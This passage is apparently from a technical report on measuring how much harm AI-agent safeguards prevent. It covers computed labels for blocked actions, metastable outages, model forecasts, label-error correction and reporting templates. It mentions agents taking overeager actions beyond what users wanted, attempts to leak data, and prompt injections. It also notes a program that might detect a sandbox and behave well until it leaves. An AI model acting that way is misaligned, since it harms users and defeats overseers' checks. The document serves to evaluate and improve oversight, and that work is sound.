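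The table lists common connected systems and what an engineer gains by adding them to a copy.

| Connected system | What to add to the copy | What the engineer can compute | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database trigger | The trigger's code | Further row changes and outgoing messages | What recipients do |
| Replica | A second server and its usual queries | Copied changes and slower searches | How users react to delays |
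| Automatic deployment | The deployment rules and tests | Whether the change would have gone live | Whether someone would have stopped it |
| Automatic failover | The health checks and their timing | Which servers the system would have removed | How it would have behaved under unusual load |
| Programs that retry requests | Request rates, queue limits and retry rules | Whether an overload would have lasted | Retry rules at other companies |
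| Outside service | A recording stand-in | The request it would have received | Its reply and later actions |

Accounting for a connected system can also reduce the estimated harm. Suppose a safeguard blocks an agent from pushing a change that deletes a website's login page. The website's owner uses software that tests each change and publishes it automatically if the tests pass. If the engineer runs those tests in the copy and one fails, the change would never have reached the website, but if they all pass, it would have been live within minutes.

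But each addition can introduce errors. If an engineer predicts each of five links in a chain correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right only about 77% of the time. The copies also all have to be from the same moment, which is difficult when different teams or companies run the systems.

### Overloads that outlast their cause

Some failures continue after someone has fixed whatever started them. Researchers call these metastable failures.

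AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how a timing error late on October 19, 2025 left the DNS record for DynamoDB, an Amazon database service, empty in one region. Engineers restored the record 2 hours and 37 minutes later. By then, the system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost its leases on many of them, and it can't start new virtual machines on a server without a lease. It tried to renew the leases all at once, but the renewals took so long that they timed out and had to start again.

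Amazon had no established recovery procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, but a backlog in another system then caused further delays. The service for starting virtual machines didn't fully recover until 11 hours and 25 minutes after the DNS record was restored. For part of that time, automatic health checks also took working equipment out of service. A diff of the original error would have shown the empty record but none of these later effects.

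*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) simulates a much simpler case, a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. A client that gets no answer within 5 seconds resends the request, up to five times. The simulation raises the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returns it to 5.

The server recovered when its queue had room for 35 waiting requests but stayed overloaded when it had room for 150. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, so clients give up and retry long before the server reaches their requests. Retries can turn 5 requests a second into as many as 30, which keeps the queue full. A full queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, so the server answers requests before clients retry them.

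An engineer could use a simulation like this to test whether a blocked command, such as one that shuts down half the servers for ten minutes, would have caused a lasting overload. Isaacs and colleagues' simplest model takes seconds to run, and a more detailed simulation minutes. The predictions are approximate. In a test on real cloud equipment, retries made up a 20% larger share of requests after the surge than they did in the simulation. The researchers simulated at most three dependent services, far fewer than the DynamoDB outage affected.

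Testing each service separately can miss metastable failures. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces these failures to components that recover well by themselves but keep disturbing each other. For example, a client that retries lost requests and a server that answers every request are each behaving sensibly, but together they can keep an overload going. The problem can disappear if the server handles new requests before retries, so the copy used for testing needs both components and the rule that decides which requests go first. The researchers offer a method for predicting such failures, which they call a "modest first step".

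These failures are rare but serious. Huang (2022) reports that a search of more than 600 public incident reports found 21 such failures. They most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours, and engineers' mistakes triggered about 45% of them. Companies mostly publish reports on serious outages, so these figures don't measure how often a blocked command would have caused such a failure.

Metastable failures also make it harder to say how much harm a block prevented. Brooker (2021) quotes an earlier paper's view that the root cause is the loop that keeps the failure going, because many different triggers can start the failure. Suppose a safeguard blocks a command on Tuesday that would have caused a six-hour outage, but a surge in customers causes the same outage on Friday, and engineers then fix the loop. The block only postponed the outage, because if the command had run, engineers would have fixed the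 loop on Tuesday and Friday's surge would have done no harm.

### Forecasts by language models

A language model can at least make a forecast where a copy can't help. Some recent safeguards use one to predict an action's consequences before the agent takes it. SafePred predicts the immediate result and later risks, and uses them to block a step or change the agent's plan. SeerGuard predicts the next screen when an agent operates a phone. JANUS trains its predictions to improve the final safety judgment. That may make it better at deciding which actions to approve, but a forecast can lead to the right decision and still be wrong about what would happen, which would make it a poor label for the blocked action's effects.

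Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested how reliable such forecasts are in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026). Seven models read records of agents' work up to a certain action and predicted whether that action or a later one would break a safety rule. The researchers compared these predictions with the recorded actions. The forecasts covered up to six actions in digital work and up to three in simulated household tasks.

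Several models caught a much smaller share of the risky actions when forecasting beyond the first action, though their overall accuracy stayed fairly steady. This can happen when most actions are safe. If 10 of 100 later actions break a rule and a model flags only two of them, with no false alarms, its accuracy is 92% but its recall is 20%. An operator who used such forecasts to label blocked calls would miss most of the later harm.

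The comparison relied on records of what each agent did next, and a blocked call has no such record. It also covered only the agents' own actions. The results are therefore not evidence that a model can forecast whether staff would have noticed a deletion or a bank would have returned a payment.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether forecasts made agents safer. These are the results for one agent, running on Qwen3.5-27B, on the digital tasks. Both scores run from 0 to 100. The safety score falls when an agent uses tools or data it shouldn't, or sends information where it shouldn't go.

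| Information supplied before an action | Safety score | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Forecasts the agent could request and ignore | 73.4 | 84.4 |
| Forecasts that could block the action | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Blocking forecasts with irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Blocking forecasts, reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of running the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Reversing the forecasts gave the highest safety score, probably because the agent got so little done that it had few chances to break a rule. A higher safety score is therefore weak evidence that the forecasts were right. On average across the agents tested, letting forecasts block actions used about six times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as running without forecasts.

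Running each proposed action in a sandbox produced nearly the same safety score as a model's forecast, although observing a single command's effects had greatly reduced mistaken blocks in Wu and colleagues' tests. The sandbox checked only one action at a time, and the agent still broke rules later in some tasks. Similarly, an accurate computed label for a call doesn't show what the agent would have done afterward.

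An engineer can learn more about the agent's next steps by letting it continue in the copy several times. If the agent loses data in 7 of 20 continuations, the label could include a 35% chance of further loss. This works best when the agent would have continued alone. If it would have asked the user a question, someone has to invent the answer, and a different answer could change what follows.

### Stating the remaining uncertainty

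A single figure for prevented harm hides these uncertainties. A label can instead include a time window, a boundary and a range.

The time window is the period in which harm counts. A window that closed when DynamoDB recovered would have left out the 11 hours when customers had trouble starting virtual machines. For PocketOS, a label written after one day would have recorded the loss of three months of data, while one written after a week could have recorded the recovery. Longer windows include more consequences but leave more time for unrelated events to affect the outcome. An operator could report harm after a day and after 30 days, choosing both periods before looking at the cases.

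The boundary determines whose losses count. For S3, it could include the storage service alone, all of Amazon's services, or the businesses that relied on them. When a British bank refunds a customer, the loss disappears if the boundary includes only the customer, but moves to the bank if the boundary includes both. The label should name every organization within the boundary, since "total harm" could refer to any of these choices.

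The range runs from the lowest harm to the highest across the responses that could plausibly have followed:

lowest h(D, r) ≤ H ≤ highest h(D, r)

Suppose a safeguard blocks an agent from deleting a storage volume at 4 p.m. on a Friday. The volume holds scanned invoices that the accounts team uses only on weekdays. The hosting provider would have emailed a deletion notice and allowed 48 hours to undo it. If someone had read the email in time, restoring the volume would have taken one hour of staff time, at $80. If nobody had read it until 9 a.m. on Monday, 65 hours after the deletion, the team would have had to scan the invoices again, which would have taken 150 hours and cost $12,000.

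The label could read, "Within 30 days, the company would have lost between $80 and $12,000 in staff time, depending on whether someone read the deletion notice by 4 p.m. on Sunday." The engineer could then check how often staff read those emails at weekends. If they had opened 9 of the last 10 weekend notices in time, the expected loss would be $1,272, though ten notices are too few for a precise estimate. The label should also keep the full range, because $1,272 is an average and the block would have saved either $80 or $12,000.

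## Counting prevented harm with computed labels

Each label, like the one for the storage volume, covers one blocked action. To estimate how much harm a safeguard prevents, an operator has to combine hundreds of labels, some wrong, and account for the actions that have no label. The companies that deploy approvers currently publish other kinds of figures.

### How developers score approvers now

Anthropic's article on building auto mode gives error rates for three sets of tool calls. In a set of 10,000 calls from the company's own employees, auto mode blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 generated attempts to leak data.

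The 52 overeager actions come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterward. A refused action never ran, so its label is the employee's opinion. A flagged action may have run, but only because nothing blocked it. With only 52 actions, a 17% miss rate is about nine misses, which is consistent with a true rate from 9% to 30%. The article doesn't describe any check that each of the 10,000 ordinary calls was harmless.

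The share of auto mode's blocks that prevented harm depends on both these rates and how often agents attempt something harmful. If 10 calls in 10,000 were harmful, a safeguard with these error rates would block about 8 harmful calls and 40 harmless ones, so 17% of its blocks would prevent harm. If 100 were harmful, the share would be 68%.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Nothing dangerous ran even when a tester clicked "approve", so the label "dangerous" is based on the researchers' choice of command rather than on an observed outcome. Since every planted command was dangerous, the test couldn't measure mistaken blocks.

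The same announcement compares real sessions that the company's safety pipeline had flagged. A model graded each session and labeled 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This is closer to a measure of prevented harm. But the company didn't assign users to the two modes at random, and the percentages depend on which sessions the pipeline flags. If the pipeline flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the 2.4% would fall even if auto mode prevented no more harm.

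OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar safeguard called auto-review, in which a second agent examines requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second agent approved 99.1% of such requests in a sample of real work, measured against requests that users had approved. Users approve almost everything (97% of prompts in Claude Code, by Anthropic's count), so some of those approvals were probably mistakes.

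Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases to test auto-review on dangerous actions. It caught 90.3% of the overeager actions and 99.3% of the prompt injections, which are attempts to hijack an agent through text it reads. The 99.3% covers three kinds of attack. The rate drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions, data tampering and other categories are included, mostly because auto-review classified the missed cases as too minor to block. The researchers often agreed, so the labels of those cases are in doubt.

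An illustrative snapshot covers 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Auto-review examined 720 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The snapshot doesn't include what the seven denied actions would have done.

The labels behind these companies' figures record either what somebody thought of an action or what a test's writer intended. They are useful for comparing approvers, but none of them is an observed outcome of a blocked action.

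The tests in *AgentGuard* (2026), which presents a safeguard for coding agents, are more direct. Reviewers compared runs with and without the safeguard, and counted a "safety gain" when it prevented an abnormal action that had occurred in the unguarded run. They found 129 gains in 300 runs, 100 of which preserved all the legitimate work. The abnormal action's effect was observable because the unguarded agent carried it out. But an agent may behave differently the second time by chance, and an operator can't run a customer's live task both with and without the safeguard.

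### A month of 1,000 blocked actions

Suppose a safeguard blocks 1,000 actions in a month, after the operator merges repeated attempts at the same action so that each prevented loss counts only once. Engineers can compute the effects of 620 actions, and graders judge 90 of those 620 harmful. The other 380 have no computed label.

| Type of action | Blocked | Computed | Graded harmful | Possible harmful share |
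|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands and file deletions | 400 | 360 | 40 | 10–20% |
| Database changes | 250 | 200 | 45 | 18–38% |
| Cloud configuration | 150 | 60 | 5 | 3–63% |
| Messages, payments and other outside services | 200 | 0 | – | 0–100% |
| All | 1,000 | 620 | 90 | 9–47% |

Without labels, the harmful share could be anything from 0% to 100%. With them, it is between 9%, if all 380 unlabeled actions were harmless, and 47%, if all 380 were harmful. The gap of 38 percentage points equals the share of actions without labels.

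Economists call this approach partial identification. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) illustrates it with a study of whether people who are homeless on a given date have a home six months later. Some participants drop out, so the data alone limit the possible answers but don't determine a single one. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that researchers should report such limits, even though many prefer a single number based on assumptions they can't defend.

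The harmful share of blocked actions is the safeguard's precision. The same labels also narrow the estimate of its recall, the share of all harmful actions that it blocked. If the operator knows of 40 harmful actions that the safeguard allowed that month, recall is between 69% (90 of 130) and 92% (470 of 510).

### Correcting for errors in the labels

The range of 9% to 47% assumes that all 620 labels are right. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and it works equally well for labels:

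corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of harmful actions that get a harmful label, and specificity is the share of harmless actions that get a harmless one. Suppose that sensitivity is 0.90 and specificity is 0.98. The observed share is 90/620, or 0.1452, so the corrected share is

(0.1452 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.1422

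That is about 88 of the 620 actions. The correction is small because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. The labels would have been wrong for about 9 of the 88 harmful actions and about 11 of the harmless ones.

The estimate is much more sensitive to specificity than this suggests. If specificity were 0.90, the same 90 labels would imply only 35 harmful actions. Most blocked actions in this example are harmless, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces many false alarms.

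An operator has to estimate both rates from a limited number of tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for the resulting uncertainty. If the rates come from tests on 100 harmful and 100 harmless actions, the 95% interval for the month runs from about 55 to 113 harmful actions. Under the paper's rule for dividing a fixed number of tests, the operator would test roughly three harmless actions for every harmful one here.

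The formula gives a negative result when the observed share of harmful labels is lower than the false alarm rate. For example, if labels wrongly mark 10% of harmless actions as harmful, the corrected share is negative for the 60 cloud changes, of which 5 (8.3%) were labeled harmful. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the same correction for a model's judgments, replaces negative results with zero. An operator who does this shouldn't treat the zero as evidence that no harm occurred.

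The correction also can't help when a labeling system reports no harm at all. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food orders. Its automatic quality gate failed none of 100 test conversations, but people who read them confirmed 23 defects. A model that scored the conversations had often detected such problems, but the gate didn't use its scores. A labeling script that records "unknown" as "no effect" would cause the same kind of failure, and no formula could recover the missing harm.

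### Adding harm that comes later

By the corrected count, 532 of the 620 actions would have done no direct harm. Some might still have led to harm through people or connected systems. Suppose the operator follows up 500 allowed actions whose computed effects looked harmless and finds that 10 led to harm within 30 days. Applying that 2% rate to the 532 adds about 11 actions to the 88 that would have done direct harm, for a total of 99.

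This allowance is much less certain than the correction for label errors, so the operator should try other values. With no allowance the total is 88, and with 5% it is 115. The sensitivity estimate should cover only harm that graders could have recognized from the direct effect, because otherwise the operator would count some of the later harm twice.

The month's total is 99 if none of the 380 unlabeled actions was harmful and 479 if all of them were. Including the confidence interval for label errors widens the range to 66 to 503, or 7% to 50% of all blocked actions. Most of that width comes from missing labels. Computing effects for another 100 actions would narrow the range by 10 percentage points, while eliminating errors in the existing labels would narrow it by about 6, so this operator should work on coverage first.

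### The 380 actions without labels

The evidence doesn't support replacing the range of 66 to 503 harmful actions with a single estimate of 160. That estimate assumes that the other 380 actions are harmful at the same estimated rate as the computed ones, 16% (99 of 620).

The actions without labels differ too much from the labeled ones for the average to be a reasonable substitute. Of the 380 without labels, 200 are messages, payments and other calls to outside services, and the labeled group contains none of these. Their effects would have left the system, so any harm would also have been harder to undo. If half of the 380 were harmful, the total would be 289. If most were routine emails that an overcautious approver blocked, and only 2% were harmful, it would be 107. Manski calls the use of untenable assumptions to fill such gaps "wishful extrapolation".

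A less drastic option is to assume a limit on how much the two groups differ, which *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls a bounded-variation assumption. If the harmful share among the 380 is within 10 percentage points of 16%, the total is between 122 and 198. But the operator needs a reason for choosing 10 points, and it's hard to see what would justify that figure when comparing payments with file deletions.

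It would be better to investigate a random sample of, say, 40 of the 380. Engineers could spend several hours on each case, asking the hosting provider what it could have restored or the supplier what it would have done with the order. If they judged 12 of the 40 harmful, the rate for the whole group would probably be between 18% and 45%, and the month's total between 168 and 272, leaving aside errors in the other labels. If the engineers can't settle some of the 40, they should calculate the range twice, once counting those cases as harmless and once as harmful.

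### Three checks on the labels

The operator can estimate sensitivity and specificity in three ways, each with a different weakness.

Engineers can test the grading as well as the computed diffs by having graders label a random sample of allowed actions without knowing what happened, then comparing the labels with the actual outcomes. But harmful actions are rare among allowed ones, so the estimate of sensitivity will be imprecise. If 1% are harmful, a sample of 2,000 would contain about 20. If the graders identify 18 of 20, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 70% to 97%. The estimate of specificity would be much more precise because it would rest on about 1,980 harmless actions.

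**Planted actions.** Engineers add calls with known results to the set awaiting labels. Anthropic's test changed only the text of a prompt, but here someone has to run each planted call on a disposable system to find out what it does. Operators can plant as many harmful cases as they need. Invented cases may be easier than real ones, so the set should include cases that a copy is likely to get wrong, such as a script that schedules a deletion for midnight. Wu and colleagues warn that a program could also detect the sandbox and behave well until it leaves, and neither of their benchmarks tests this.

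The people who build the labeling system shouldn't see all of the planted cases. Anthropic strengthened auto mode against attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which then tested it on attacks Anthropic had not seen. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Without these unseen attacks, nobody could have told whether auto mode had improved in general or only against the attacks Anthropic had studied.

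A safe twin differs from its dangerous counterpart only in the code behind the command, so twins can be used to check whether the labels reflect what the code does. Caper, which runs each command in a copy, blocked one of 102 twins, an error rate with a 95% interval of 0.2% to 5.3%. If an operator's labels had the same record, the estimate for the example month would range from 67 to 99 harmful actions among the 620, even with sensitivity fixed at 0.90. A useful set of twins may therefore need several hundred pairs.

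### From allowed actions to blocked ones

The selective labels problem also affects error rates measured on allowed actions. Blocked database deletions are more likely than allowed ones to involve an unfamiliar script or a table that many programs use, and engineers are more likely to misjudge their effects.

Some of the differences may not appear in the records. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) examines cases where an unrecorded factor influences both the decision and the outcome. For example, a person may refuse a deletion because a colleague mentioned that the table was in use. If the operator matches that deletion to allowed ones by command and table size, they will look alike, although the refused one was more dangerous.

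Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen formula remains valid if harmful actions are more common among blocked calls than in the tests, provided that the error rates are the same in both. But if sensitivity on blocked actions were 0.70 and specificity 0.90, the 90 harmful labels would correspond to 47 harmful actions, and the estimate of 88 would be nearly twice the true number.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge's error rates can vary with the model it is judging. Fiedler had language models mark two other models' answers to biology questions, and measured each judge's accuracy as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. One judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers but only 0.09 on the other's. In one comparison, using a single set of error rates for both models made the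 better one look worse, with high apparent confidence.

Fiedler recommends measuring a judge's accuracy separately for each group before applying one group's error rates to another. Overrides offer a limited way to measure accuracy for blocked actions. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, a user can approve a denied action for one retry, which the reviewer examines again. If the action then runs, the operator can compare its computed label with what happened. Users mostly override blocks they consider mistaken, so overridden actions are probably safer than other blocked ones. Overridden actions can therefore help check the labels, but they shouldn't be used to estimate what share of blocked actions would have been harmful.

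### Separate results for each tool

A single error rate or harmful share can also hide large differences between tools. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with 128 requests such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", each with a fixed list of targets the user had authorized. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and auto mode blocked 49.

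| Task | Blocked | Unauthorized target | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel jobs | 21 | 15 | 71% |
| Delete stored files | 7 | 6 | 86% |
| Delete branches | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| Restart services | 14 | 1 | 7% |
| All | 49 | 27 | 55% |

The overall figure of 55% describes none of the four tasks well. If agents restarted services more often, that figure would fall even if auto mode stayed the same. The numbers for each task are small, and an unauthorized action isn't necessarily harmful, but the difference between 1 of 14 and 15 of 21 is too large to ignore.

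Error rates also depend on the tasks tested. Auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorized actions in this test, compared with the 17% that Anthropic reported. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to their deliberately ambiguous requests and don't consider the figures contradictory. Some of the missed actions were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without review.

The type of harm matters as well as the tool. With Caper as the approver, 2.6% of Wu and colleagues' code-tampering tasks on SABER ended in harm, compared with 14.3% of their data-destruction tasks. An operator should therefore calculate sensitivity and specificity separately for each large group of actions, correct each group's count, and add the counts. Groups too small for a reliable correction should keep their full range.

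### A reporting template

*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) points out that a block can redirect an agent's work instead of ending it. If the agent then gets the same result another way, even a correct label overstates the benefit of the block.

A report for the example month could begin, "The safeguard blocked 1,000 actions, of which between 66 and 503 would have done harm within 30 days if they had run." The rest of the report should let a reader recalculate that range with different assumptions. It should also give the severity of the harm, because a lost draft and a lost customer table each add one to the count. The month and the entries below are invented.

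| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Safeguard | Approver's version, policy and settings; dates of any changes |
| Blocked actions | 1,000, after merging repeated attempts |
| Coverage | 620 (62%): 410 run in a copy, 150 previewed with a dry run, 60 by static analysis |
| Graded harmful | 90: 66 mild, 24 severe |
| Graders | Two people and one model, none of whom knew which actions the safeguard had blocked |
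| Accuracy of labels | Sensitivity 0.90, from 100 planted harmful actions; specificity 0.98, from 100 safe twins |
| Corrected count | 88 of 620; 95% interval 55 to 113 |
| Allowance for later harm | 2% (11 actions), from a follow-up of 500 allowed actions |
| Time and boundary | Harm within 30 days to the company and its customers |
| Not computed | 380: 200 calls to outside services, 90 cloud changes, 50 database changes, 40 shell commands |
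| Treatment of missing labels | All harmless for the lower limit, all harmful for the upper limit |
| Results by tool | Coverage, harmful count and range for each type of action |
| Same result by another route | Number of blocked actions whose effect the agent later achieved anyway |
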